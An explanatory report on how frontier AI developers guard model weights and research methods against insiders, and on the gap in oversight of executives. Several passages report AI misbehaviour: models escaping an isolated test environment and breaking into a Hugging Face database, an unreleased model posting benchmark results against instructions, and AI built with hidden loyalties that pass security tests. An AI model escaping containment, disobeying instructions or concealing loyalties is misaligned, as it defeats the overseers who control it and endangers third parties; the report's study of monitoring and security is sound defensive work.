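# Corporate oversight of employees who work on powerful AI projects: internal reporting, superiors and the accountability gap

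## What is guarded, who can reach it and who oversees them

Corporate oversight of employees who work on powerful artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the rules, technical controls and reporting routes that AI companies use to try to stop their employees from misusing or stealing the most capable models. It matters most at frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train models at or near the highest level of capability. Governments have long used similar measures in their secret programmes.

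An insider is anyone with legitimate access to an organisation's systems or premises, including staff, contractors and executives. An insider-threat programme is the people, rules and software an organisation uses to prevent, detect and investigate harm by insiders. It typically limits who can access sensitive systems and records what identified users do there (activity monitoring). It may also screen people, require at least two authorised people to approve a sensitive action (joint approval), and ask staff to report concerns. These measures mainly affect ordinary employees and are harder to apply to their superiors.

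### Weights

The most valuable thing a frontier developer guards is its model's weights, which CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes as billions of numerical parameters adjusted during training. The adjustments are made a little at a time, over an enormous quantity of text and other data, until the model performs well. The final weights determine how the model behaves, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable computers can run the model without the developer.

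A model with one trillion weights takes up one terabyte if each weight is stored in one byte, and two terabytes if each is stored in two. A file that size fits on an ordinary hard drive, but it is large enough for a transfer out of a data centre to stand out from ordinary traffic, which is why some security designs cap the amount of data that can leave a protected system in a given time.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government licensing of frontier models, treats access to the weights as functionally equivalent to having trained the model, without the hundreds of millions of dollars that training costs. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes a more careful statement from RAND, the American research institute whose security levels run from SL1 (amateur attackers) to SL5 (the top operations of the most capable states). RAND wrote that weights combine the results of costly computing,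 data preparation and algorithmic work, and that in some cases, but not all, a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of the training cost. RAND's caution is warranted because a thief still needs the chips and engineers to run a very large model, and does not learn how to train the next one from the weights alone.

A developer cannot recall a copy of its model once someone else holds it. While a model runs only on the developer's own machines, the developer can refuse requests, close accounts and repair faults. In 2026, for example, Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used its model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. These measures do not work on a copy that runs elsewhere, and its holder can make more copies without access to the original.

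The safety training inside the weights gives little protection either. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, for less than $200 of computing. It also reports that Yang and colleagues did something similar with roughly one hundred examples. Those models were far smaller than today's largest, so the results don't indicate what it would cost to alter a frontier model, but they do show that removing safety training can be very cheap compared with the original training.

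Some developers publish their weights, as the Chinese company Moonshot does with its Kimi models. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit the practice, arguing that open models help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities. Their argument concerns models that a developer has chosen to release. An insider who takes weights without permission deprives the developer of that choice, perhaps before anyone has finished testing the model.

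### Code, methods and unrestricted models

Source code is the human-written software that trains, tests and serves a model, or that customers use to work with it. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally released 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming assistant, through a packaging error, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). The leak exposed proprietary technology and internal plans, but nobody could use it to run Claude itself. At forty characters a line, that is about 20 megabytes of code, or one fifty-thousandth of a terabyte. A cap on outgoing data designed around weights therefore does little to protect code, whose security depends more on limiting who can read it.

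Research methods are harder still to contain. They include the recipe for a training run, the results of experiments and the knowledge of which ideas failed. Some of this is in documents and chat messages, and some is only in people's heads. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* describes how staff often move between AI companies, and researchers who move take their experience with them. Methods may help a rival build several later models, whereas weights give it only the current one.

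An insider can also do harm without removing anything. Frontier developers use new models internally for weeks or months before release. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that GPT-4 spent roughly six months in internal use at OpenAI, and that Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing it. Developers also keep "helpful-only" versions, which lack the public product's safety filters, because evaluators need to see what a model can do when it does not refuse. A malicious employee could use such a version for a cyberattack or weapons research. To notice this, an overseer needs records of what people ask the models to do.

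According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails and a more capable unreleased model escaped from an isolated test environment in July 2026. They then broke into a database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. No malicious employee was involved, but one would have had access to the same capabilities.

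### Who can reach what

Outsiders know little about access inside these companies. Delaney and colleagues propose that each developer tell regulators how many employees and contractors can query its riskiest internal models, how many can fine-tune them (train them further), and how many can access the weights. They want a separate count for versions with reduced safety filters, and they would include the weights of retired models that are still highly capable. They acknowledge that some of these requests, particularly on insider threats, go beyond current industry practice.

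The table gives a general picture, drawn mostly from what each job requires. Actual permissions differ between companies.

| Group | What the work typically lets them reach | Why it matters to an overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Internal models, source code, experimental results; sometimes helpful-only versions | They need wide access, and unusual requests can be part of the job |
| Infrastructure engineers | The machines that store, move and run the weights | They work closest to the weights themselves |
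| Security staff | Activity records, alarms and access permissions | They run the controls that apply to everyone, themselves included |
| Contractors | Whatever the contract covers, from testing a model to cleaning an office | Another firm may employ and screen them |
| Executives | Strategy, budgets and confidential plans; the authority to grant access | They command the people who would have to refuse them |

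Employees can have access to far more information than their jobs require. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports that five people familiar with the company told Reuters in late 2026 that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared store, and that anyone with access to it could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The density of the store may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now sift through that much material. OpenAI answered that much of its most sensitive work is in separate stores with strict access controls, and that the shared store does not contain the weights. If so, the company restricted access to the weights more tightly than access to much of the knowledge related to them.

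Contractors with no computer access can still see sensitive information. Mint reports that OpenAI tells employees to wipe their whiteboards in case someone has compromised kitchen or cleaning staff. Executives seldom need to handle model weights themselves, because they can order, approve or fund what others do with them.

Fast hiring makes all these groups harder to oversee, and the leading companies have quickly added thousands of employees. Aviv Nahum, whose company Above Security sells software for detecting insider risk, argues that companies usually verify a person's identity and then trust what the person does. That approach can miss an employee who was harmless when hired but became a risk two years later.

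### Oversight runs down and reports run up

Authority over access and information about problems travel along the same line in opposite directions:

```
Oversight:    board > chief executive > security chief > manager > employee
Reports:      employee > manager > security chief > chief executive > board
Side routes:  employee > legal staff, hotline, internal audit,
              the board directly, or a public authority
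```

The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. The chief executive sets priorities and budgets for the security chief, who designs the controls and runs the monitoring. Managers decide which members of their teams need which access. Real companies divide these roles less neatly. OpenAI has a chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, but NDTV reports that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive overseeing product development, recently took charge of an initiative to secure the company's internal systems. In August 2026 Sottiaux moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on security infrastructure. An executive with that much authority can get security work done quickly, but must also weigh it against the speed of product development.

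OpenAI (2026) had its board's Safety and Security Committee oversee its review of the Hugging Face incident, and brought in external advisers. This is ordinary downward oversight, and how much it achieves depends on what the committee can find out without going through the managers it oversees.

Reports pass up the management chain one level at a time, and any superior along the way can stop them. Companies therefore add internal reporting channels, which let staff raise concerns inside the organisation with or without giving their names. Legal staff can judge whether a concern raises a legal issue, but they act for the company and owe no duty to the employee who comes to them. A hotline can conceal the caller's name, but whoever reads the report may work for the executive it concerns. Internal audit, which checks whether controls work, reports to the board rather than to the managers it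 checks. An employee may also write directly to a board member.

Only a public authority is fully outside the company. Reporting to one is usually the riskiest option for the employee, since it exposes them to retaliation such as dismissal, demotion or legal threats.

### The accountability gap

The accountability gap is the difference between the oversight of ordinary staff and the oversight of the superiors who direct them, run the monitoring and receive their warnings. It takes three forms.

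*A superior is told and does not act.* The controls on employees may work, and employees may do what the company asked of them, yet the warning goes no further. Staff at OpenAI raised security concerns with top leaders and the board over several years, according to the people who spoke to Reuters, and some came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. OpenAI disputes this and says it has invested heavily in its security programme. The accounts come from unnamed people, and employees who see one danger closely may not know what management weighed against it. However, three people said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, and the company's reply that it now does is consistent with their account. A partial remedy is a second reporting route that ends with someone who has the power to act and must give an answer.

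*A superior is the risk and controls the monitoring.* A second route helps much less if it leads back to the same person. Activity monitoring depends on people who decide what to record, which alarms to pursue and when to close an investigation. If the security chief answers only to the chief executive, an alarm about the chief executive goes to someone whose job the chief executive controls. Joint approval is also weaker when one approver can dismiss the other. Delaney and colleagues define the insider threat in terms of employees and contractors with privileged access, and their list of evidence for regulators includes vetting, security violations and head counts. The list has no separate entry for executives or for the independence of those who monitor them, so a company could provide everything on it without addressing this form of the gap. This form is also the hardest to document, because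 the person under suspicion can influence the records.

*Nobody outside can check either of these.* California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to send the state regular reports on the risks of internal use. Transformer reported in July 2026 that companies file these reports privately, that the law sets no minimum standard for their content, and that a single adviser in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services reviews them. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said of the companies' practices, "There's no way to know from the outside." Companies therefore largely decide for themselves what to disclose. In one case, at least ten weeks passed before OpenAI told the public that an unreleased model had posted its benchmark results online against instructions.

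Some of this secrecy is justified, because a published description of who has access and what the monitoring looks for would help a malicious insider. Delaney and colleagues therefore want that information in a confidential annex for regulators. But the annex closes the accountability gap only if the regulator has enough expertise to judge it and some way to check it against the facts, because otherwise the secrecy also protects negligent superiors.

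### The record on theft

The weights of Meta's LLaMA and of a Mistral model have leaked, but both leaks began with copies that the developers had given to outsiders.

In a more recent case, Fireworks AI, which runs and adapts models for business customers, suffered two intrusions in October 2026. Intruders first used internal Fireworks credentials to get into customer accounts. Later that month, an intruder used an outside cloud provider to reach the company's development machines, according to Greig (2026) in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Fireworks confirmed that for a limited set of accounts the damage extended to "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). A Chinese summary of the company's bulletin, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*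 (杨, 2026), refers specifically to unfinished model weights.

Fireworks has now publicly confirmed that criminals gained access to model weights. The case differs in several ways from the one that worries governments. Fireworks is not a frontier developer, the models were unfinished and belonged to customers, and the published accounts do not establish that anyone copied the weights out and ran them. The accounts also describe the attackers as outside criminals and give no sign that an insider was involved. The attackers seem mainly to have wanted credentials they could use to resell access to AI services.

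No confirmed theft of a frontier developer's finished weights was publicly known by early December 2026. Headlines can suggest otherwise because writers also use "model theft" to mean learning from a model's answers, which requires no copy of the weights. The OECD entry with that phrase in its title, for example, concerns Anthropic's accusation that Chinese firms had used networks of accounts to extract Claude's capabilities in this way.

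The clean record is weak evidence that the controls work. Copying leaves the original in place, so a developer may not notice a theft, and a state that obtained a frontier model would have strong reason to keep it secret. A company that did discover a theft might hesitate to announce it. Intruders have sometimes got past the outer defences. In July 2026 three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and from there reached some internal systems, including the shared code repository. They reported what they had found, and OpenAI thanked them.

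## Expert designs for limiting and detecting the copying of a model

No theft of a frontier model has been confirmed, so the people who design controls have relied mostly on expert judgement. Much of their vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which set out the security levels SL1 to SL5. RAND interviewed 32 experts (31, according to the report's conclusion). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies and six were government specialists in information security, but only two were experts on insider threats.

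RAND used the interviews and published cases to compile a list of 38 ways someone might steal weights, from attacks on out-of-date software to bribery. The experts scored how likely each was to succeed for five levels of attacker. RAND then listed defences for each level, generally placing a defence at the lowest level where the attacker would have more than a 20% chance of success against a company with only basic security.

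The experts generally agreed that insiders are a major source of risk. Their scores imply a 60 to 80% chance that a criminal syndicate could bribe or persuade an employee to help it at an average technology company with basic security. These percentages are rough averages of opinion, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks. The percentages are therefore better for ranking dangers than for predicting how often one will occur.

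RAND's design first includes measures against insiders at SL3. A company at SL2 encrypts its weights, requires strong log-ins and guards its data centres, but RAND warns that insiders remain one of its biggest risks. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) gave a personal estimate that most frontier developers were at the time finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3.

The SL5 Task Force has since extended RAND's scheme. Thiergart co-leads this non-profit group, which includes security engineers from frontier developers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the group's first draft, came out in March 2026. It covers the parts of SL5 that take years to prepare, such as buildings and special hardware, so that developers could reach that level by 2028 or 2029. In July 2026 RAND published a companion to its own report that deals with research methods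 instead of weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes 44 ways of obtaining such methods and defines a separate set of five levels for protecting them.

These designs come from overlapping groups of people, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be. Sella Nevo and Henry Bradley helped write both RAND reports, and the first RAND report and the SL5 draft acknowledge some of the same advisers, including Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief.

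### Fewer copies and narrower access

At SL2, a company keeps its weights only on servers, not laptops. Researchers may still copy them from one server to another, so the company either blocks copies that break the rules or regularly searches its network for them. At SL3, the weights sit in a small number of centrally managed places, perhaps one each for training, research and the public service, and employees cannot simply create another. Limiting the number of copies matters because a thief needs only the worst-protected one. Thiergart said in 2025 that researchers at AI developers sometimes still had weights on their own machines, including laptops.

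SL3 also prevents authorised users from opening the weights file. They instead use software that accepts a request and returns a result, or work under tight physical or technical limits. RAND describes several arrangements and caps the number of people who may use the riskier ones.

| Kind of access | What a person can do | What keeps a full copy from leaving | RAND's ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified functions | Run the model, or train it further, through approved operations | The operations do not return the weights | No number; the public can use the model indirectly |
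| Capped output | Run any code on the weights | A limit on how much data comes out | 100 people |
| Isolated network | Work on the weights freely | No outside connections, and no storage devices in or out of the room | 50 people |
| Copying | Make a further authorised copy | Several people, including a senior executive, approve each copy | 20 people |

Certified functions suit most work. A customer can send text to the model and receive text back. A researcher can train the model further by sending in examples and a correction signal, which change the weights inside the protected system without the researcher reading them. Before certifying a function, security reviewers have to consider what it would reveal over many thousands of uses, because disclosures that are almost nothing individually may add up to a great deal.

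RAND acknowledges that many current ways of working fit none of its arrangements, because they give researchers full access to the weights. These include popular tools for debugging and for interpretability research, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. Developers would have to rebuild those tools or move the work into an isolated room. Thiergart and colleagues propose stricter limits at SL5. They would keep the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated systems where nobody may write and run code interactively and every program must pass testing and carry a cryptographic signature before it runs.

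RAND's ceilings would allow 170 people in total if nobody held more than one kind of access. RAND gives no calculation for these numbers, and its experts disagreed sharply about them. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access is cut aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified.

RAND argues that safer interfaces make the number of people with access less important. That seems right for copying, since 100 people who can each extract a small amount of data pose less danger than 20 who can each copy the whole file. But the argument doesn't settle how many people a developer can trust to make full copies.

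### Joint approval, sign-off and delay

At SL3, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, meaning code that handles or protects the weights. The rule stops a dishonest or deceived employee from acting alone and gives a colleague the chance to notice an honest mistake. RAND stresses that the rule must have no override, because an emergency bypass would let one person act alone. Security staff also review sensitive actions before they take effect, and RAND accepts that this may cause significant delay.

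Copying the whole model requires stricter controls. A developer sometimes has a good reason to do it, such as opening a new data centre. Several people, including a key executive such as the security chief, must approve each copying operation and fix the number of copies in advance, so an engineer with permission to make copies cannot do so at will. The company monitors and records the operation.

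SL4 adds a wait of at least 24 hours between proposing a change to the interface code and adopting it. Without this wait, an intruder who controlled two employees' computers could propose a change and approve it overnight. The delay gives the rest of the team time to see the change and block it.

Thiergart and colleagues would require two people to approve operations on the model's weights, at least one of them a "custodian" from the most closely vetted group of staff. They want this rule enforced technically as well as in writing, for example by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither approver holds all of it. Two authorised people must also be present at all times in the rooms that house the protected systems. Their draft builds on a catalogue of controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which advises organisations to consider rotating approvers to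 make collusion harder.

These controls depend on approvers being able to refuse, which is doubtful when one is the other's superior. RAND touches on this problem at SL4. It recommends that staff know how to report suspected illegitimate access to someone outside the organisation if a senior official is involved, and that the security team be able to veto, in practice as well as on paper, product and network decisions that weaken security.

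### Records, alerts and decoys

Even a company at SL1 records which account opened the weights and when. At SL2 it records every sensitive interaction in a log that accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to edit old ones. Without that protection, an insider with enough privileges could alter the log to hide their actions, and investigators could not trust it.

SL4 moves the protection into hardware. A one-way link can carry the records to a separate network with no physical path back, so the main system's administrators cannot alter them there. Somebody still runs the separate network, however, and decides who reads the records.

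Automated alerts at SL3 flag unusual activity, such as a jump in the volume of outgoing data, very long connections, or more model output than a human could read. Security staff also inspect samples of the traffic. The software has to add up each person's activity over time, because many small sessions can make a large total.

At SL4, security staff instead define a small set of legitimate behaviours, and anything outside it raises an alert. They then either add the new behaviour to the set or treat it as a breach. This should miss fewer breaches, but it suits a narrow interface that does a few predictable things much better than a research department, where people try something new every day. RAND concedes that a company may be unable to apply it to all its systems.

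A company might set up a decoy, which security specialists call a honeypot, by placing a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has permission to use and setting an alarm to go off if anyone opens the file. Since nobody has a legitimate reason to touch it, any alarm deserves immediate attention. Most employees do not know which decoys exist.

RAND includes decoys at SL3 and calls for heavily monitored ones at SL4, but it notes that many experts consider them ineffective. Decoys seem better suited to catching an intruder who is exploring the network than an employee whose job gives them access to the real weights.

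RAND also wants companies to test these defences. At SL3 a company hires a skilled outside team and gives it employee credentials so the team can imitate an insider. At SL4 the company installs software that keeps trying to reach the internet from inside the protected system, and a separate team searches by hand for ways that data could leave. Such tests could provide much stronger evidence of whether a particular company's controls work than expert opinion does.

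### Screening and the people who notice

RAND's SL3 design calls for a background check on every employee. For those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems, it also calls for extensive screening every six months to catch changes after hiring. At SL4, RAND adds checks borrowed from US government programmes for people who handle classified data or nuclear weapons.

Thiergart and colleagues divide staff into five tiers, according to their access to the most sensitive models and to critical infrastructure. They would rescreen the lowest tier every 18 months and the highest every 13, or sooner if someone changes role or monitoring raises a concern. Their design is meant to stop a stronger adversary than SL3 is, yet it repeats the full screening of top-tier staff less than half as often and relies more on continuous monitoring between screenings. Neither document presents evidence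 for its choice of interval.

In the SL5 draft, everyone fills in a detailed disclosure form modelled on the US government's security clearance form. Investigators interview people in the top two tiers and their referees. Some staff must also report foreign contacts or upcoming travel, and those in the highest tier accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. But a private company can consult only the sources the law allows. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and leave open whether any company can do it well enough at SL5 without government help. This is one reason they rely so heavily on joint approval.

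Colleagues may notice warning signs that screening misses. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of cases from 1985 to 2017, which found that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking material, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. The figure covers only convictions, and behaviour can look more suspicious in hindsight, but it still supports RAND's advice to teach employees what to report and how. RAND also recommends an easy way for staff to report any security risk to the company's leaders, followed by an investigation.

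### Limits on outgoing data

A model's weights are far larger than any answer it gives, so a limit on the rate of outgoing data can slow the copying of the weights while still letting answers through. If the limit is low enough, moving a full copy out of the protected system would take years, even if every alarm failed.

For researchers who run their own code on the weights, RAND gives the example of a limit of 400 kilobytes (KB) an hour. Applied to a model of one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes (GB), the calculation is:

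```
400 KB x 8,760 hours in a year = 3,504,000 KB, or about 3.5 GB a year
3.5 GB / 1,000 GB              = 0.35% of the model a year
```

At the limit of roughly 110 bytes a second, a full copy would take about 285 years. RAND gives the limit as about 100 bits a second, which appears to be a mistake, since 110 bytes is 880 bits.

RAND also suggests that each approved researcher could have a monthly quota of one gigabyte to use as they wish. It would allow perhaps 50 accounts to hold a quota, which adds up to 600 GB a year, or 60% of a one-terabyte model. Fifty researchers are unlikely to conspire, but an intruder might gain control of many accounts at once. RAND's general example for this kind of access, a total of less than 1% of the weights a year, would leave less than 10 GB for all the researchers combined. Personal quotas therefore need a cap on the total as well.

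The file size is also a poor guide to how much data a thief would need. RAND tells designers to assume an effective size at least ten times smaller, for two main reasons:

- Developers may store each weight in 16 bits, but a version that keeps only four bits of each can still perform well. It takes up a quarter of the space.
- Many models use a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which only some parts of the model work on any given input. A portion of the weights, perhaps 25%, might therefore be enough to provide dangerous capabilities.

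Together these would shrink a two-terabyte model to 125 GB, one sixteenth of its size. RAND expects researchers to find further reductions, so even a tenfold margin may be too small. The table shows how much difference the assumption makes for a one-terabyte model.

| Limit | Data out in a year | Time for the full 1,000 GB | Time if 100 GB is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 285 years | 29 years |
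| One quota of 1 GB a month | 12 GB | 83 years | 8 years |
| Fifty such quotas | 600 GB | 20 months | 2 months |
| RAND's example for SL4: 5% of the weights a year | 50 GB | 20 years | 2 years |
| RAND's cap for SL5: 50 GB a month | 600 GB | 20 months | 2 months |

SL5 combines its cap, which looks surprisingly loose, with other controls. The cap applies to a completely isolated network, where several people must review and approve each removal of data, and removals should be rare. The storage devices that carry the data out may hold no more than a hundredth of the full weights. The SL4 limit is tighter and built into the hardware, for example through cables with limited capacity, so nobody can raise it by changing software. It covers every continuous connection out of the protected system, whereas the SL3 limit covers only some kinds of access.

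RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether limits on copying a model are workable. Some called them extremely useful for prevention and said they need not interfere with legitimate work. Others said they are ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

Whether a developer could work within such a limit probably depends on what the model is for. A limit of 50 GB a year allows about 1,600 bytes, or 260 English words, a second across all the connections out of one protected site. That might be enough for a small research team, but not for a chatbot with millions of users, unless the developer spread the service over many sites, each with another copy of the weights to guard. RAND says that setting the threshold accurately needs more research.

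Thiergart and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by designing for a developer whose models do AI research inside the company and create more value there than by serving customers. Systems that need a lot of data would move inside the enclave, and the enclave would strip out a model's intermediate reasoning before passing on its answer. They acknowledge that the method works only while models are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. RAND similarly warns that much smaller models with dangerous capabilities could make data limits untenable.

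The SL5 draft would also make it harder for developers to train one model across several sites, because the sites have to exchange large amounts of data. Any transfer above the draft's limit would have to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make such training infeasible, and they ask for ideas on how to solve the problem.

Better hardware could reduce the dependence on data limits. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly on the value of confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts the weights only inside a sealed area and runs only approved code there. For SL5, RAND proposes storing the weights in tamper-proof modules that can run a model but have no function for releasing its weights. In 2024, RAND knew of no such module.

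*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) still lists both technologies as work to be done. Its ranking, to which more than 20 experts and leaders contributed, places confidential computing fourth and the secure module eighth in importance. Several of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers. They disclose this interest, which bears more directly on their calls for testing and audits than on the hardware. The SL5 draft also notes gaps in the chips now on sale, whose makers do not claim to protect against physical attack. Chip designers need years to add missing features, so the work has to start before a developer needs them.

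### Why research methods need different protection

Data limits cannot protect research methods, because describing them takes so little data. A page of plain text takes up about three kilobytes, so a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour would let through more than 130 pages an hour. Employees can also share methods in conversation, without using the network. RAND focused on weights in 2024 partly for this reason, observing that an engineer could remember a model's design and take it elsewhere.

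Brass-Gershovich and colleagues address the harder problem of keeping methods secret. They say the attention mechanism, a central idea in today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Other methods might leak through a glimpse of a screen. They see no strong link between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to protect. The value can be very large. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

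The 2026 list draws on 20 experts, ten of whom attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 while the other ten contributed separately. The group was smaller than the one behind the 2024 report. Its members gave yes-or-no ratings, which were then converted to a five-point scale. Six of the 44 ways of losing a method are new to the list, and most of them involve people more than computers. They include knowledge that former employees take with them, conversations in which someone draws out information, and a stranger looking over a researcher's shoulder. The experts repeatedly named such human routes as their greatest concern, including disclosures by employees who mean no harm.

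The main remedy is to divide the research into compartments, so that each person knows only what their work requires. This does not stop people from talking, but it limits how much any one of them can give away. The separation becomes stricter at each of RAND's levels for methods:

- At level 2, teams share sensitive research only with those who need it, as an informal practice. The company also trains staff, manages departures carefully and protects whistleblowers.
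- At level 3, which is meant to withstand insiders, the company defines its compartments formally and keeps a list of who may enter each one. Software watches for information moving between them.
- At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, so that even a planted spy should reach only one. The company may circulate deliberately false details to trace a leak, and it makes staff take holidays so that irregularities can surface while they are away.
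- At level 5, nobody belongs to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Staff cannot work remotely on protected methods, face limits on travel and may have to live on site.

OpenAI's shared code store, as Reuters' sources described it, is nearly the opposite of this arrangement. AI tools can also undo the separation, because a coding assistant with access to all of a company's code might use one team's secrets to answer another team's question. The company therefore has to restrict what the assistant can read, as well as what employees can read.

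Compartments slow research, because new ideas often come from combining several lines of work. Thiergart argued in 2025 that the extreme separation typical of secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. The experts in the 2026 RAND study largely accepted that strong measures might be necessary and would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the methods were worth it. They also disagreed about soundproof rooms and shielding against electronic eavesdropping. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered these essential, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted them.

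A developer can protect some assets more strongly than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for level 4 protection for its weights but level 2 for its methods, because it thinks the weights are the more likely target. Such a company could make its current model very hard to copy while relying largely on training, good habits and confidentiality agreements to stop employees from passing on how to build the next one.

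## Analyses of oversight when senior people are the risk

RAND and the SL5 Task Force designed most of their controls for staff who need someone else's permission, but a chief executive may be the person who gives it. Superiors can grant exceptions, choose the approvers, decide what the monitoring records and who sees the results, and dismiss the investigator. Companies often make such decisions for ordinary reasons, so an overseer who sees only one has little way to tell whether it is an abuse.

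### How rank weakens approval and monitoring

Suppose two people must approve a sensitive action, and each refuses nine in ten improper requests. If they decide independently, both approve one improper request in a hundred (1/10 × 1/10). If one is the other's boss and the subordinate always follows the boss's decision, one in ten passes, the same as if the boss were the only approver.

Real subordinates defer some of the time. If *d* is the share of cases in which the subordinate simply copies the boss's decision, then:

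```
chance that an improper request passes = 0.1 x (d + (1 - d) x 0.1)

= 0.01 + 0.09d
```

| How often the subordinate copies the boss | Improper requests that pass |
|---|---|
| Never | 1% |
| One time in four | 3.25% |
| Half the time | 5.5% |
| Always | 10% |

Even occasional deference therefore triples the failures. Adding a third approver cuts them from one in a hundred to one in a thousand if that person decides independently, but does not reduce them if that person also follows the boss.

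The two approvers must also be independent of the person making the request. If that person is their superior and each approver dares to refuse only half the time, one improper request in four passes, even if the approvers never speak to each other. The risk also rises if the requester controls who approves. If each pair of approvers has a 1% chance of passing an improper request, a requester who can take a refused request to a new pair, up to ten pairs in all, has almost a 10% chance of success. A company can prevent this by assigning approvers by rota and showing each new pair any earlier refusal.

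These refusal rates are illustrative. Real rates would be hard to measure because improper requests are rare and a company may never learn that one was approved. The calculation also depends on approvers making their mistakes independently. A requester may deceive two approvers in different departments if both rely on the same explanation, so each needs a way to check the facts.

Monitoring is more fragile than joint approval. One approver can block a request by refusing it, but monitoring works only if the system records the action, someone notices it, an investigator pursues it and somebody with authority acts. If each of these four steps works 90% of the time, monitoring works about 66% of the time. A superior who controls any one step can reduce that to zero, for example by dismissing the investigator, even if nobody can edit the log.

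### What leaders might do with internal models

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research group Forethought, consider an extreme case. They argue that a small group, or even one person, could use very advanced AI to seize control of a country. They give three reasons:

- Political and military leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
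- The head of an AI project could build systems with a secret loyalty, which would pass security tests and later act on the leader's behalf.
- Senior people in a company or government could keep for themselves the best AI capabilities in cyberattack, weapons development, strategy and persuasion.

The first reason rests on the idea that leaders have always needed other people's cooperation. Staff who carry out an order also act as a check on it, since any of them might refuse or tell someone. AI could remove that check. According to Transformer, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code. An executive who wanted software built in secret would now have to involve fewer programmers. But people still run the data centres, and writing software is only a small part of seizing a state.

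Secret loyalties are harder to assess. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately trains deceptive models to test whether its monitoring catches them, so a developer can produce deceptive behaviour on purpose. Doing so without colleagues' knowledge would be more difficult, because a leader would have to hide the training data and the purpose of the work from everyone who could inspect them, or rely on those people's silence.

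The advantage of exclusive access depends on how far the internal model is ahead of anything available elsewhere, so a rival with a similar model would reduce it. Exclusive access can continue after a model is announced. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access to a small set of cybersecurity partners and did not plan a general release. Delaney and colleagues expect developers to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because competitors would benefit too.

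The step from misusing a model to taking over a country is the most speculative part of Forethought's argument, and no AI company's leader is publicly known to have attempted it. The case for overseeing leaders doesn't depend on the risk of a takeover, because an executive could do serious harm by using an unrestricted model to break into a critic's accounts, or by giving a copy of the weights to a favoured partner.

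Forethought proposes enforcing rules against misuse, auditing models for secret loyalties and sharing the most capable systems with several parties. This last proposal conflicts with the view of some RAND experts, who want to cut access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer. Restricting access reduces the number of people who could steal the weights, but it also leaves fewer witnesses to a leader's misconduct, and those witnesses may owe their positions to that leader. A developer can reduce the conflict by letting more people use and test a model through an interface that does not release the weights. Each additional user could still misuse the model, so the interface needs its own monitoring.

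*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, describes a similar danger inside a company in one scenario, where an executive and a few researchers have privileged access to a powerful internal system. The paper proposes an independent board, preferably with outside members, to decide on the internal use of such systems. It also calls for audit trails, approval by several parties and reviews of how people use the systems.

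*AI Behind Closed Doors* warns, in a footnote that refers to OpenAI, that a company can disband or overrule such a board. This is a serious weakness, because the leaders the board exists to restrain have the most reason to abolish it. Writing the board into the company's charter or requiring it by law would make it harder to remove, but also harder to correct if it worked badly.

### How risk reports could overlook executives

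Delaney and colleagues want each developer to give regulators a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the internal use of a model is acceptably safe. For insiders, the argument is based on their means, motive and opportunity. The developer would report at least every three months, and would submit a new report within 14 days if any of these factors became significantly worse.

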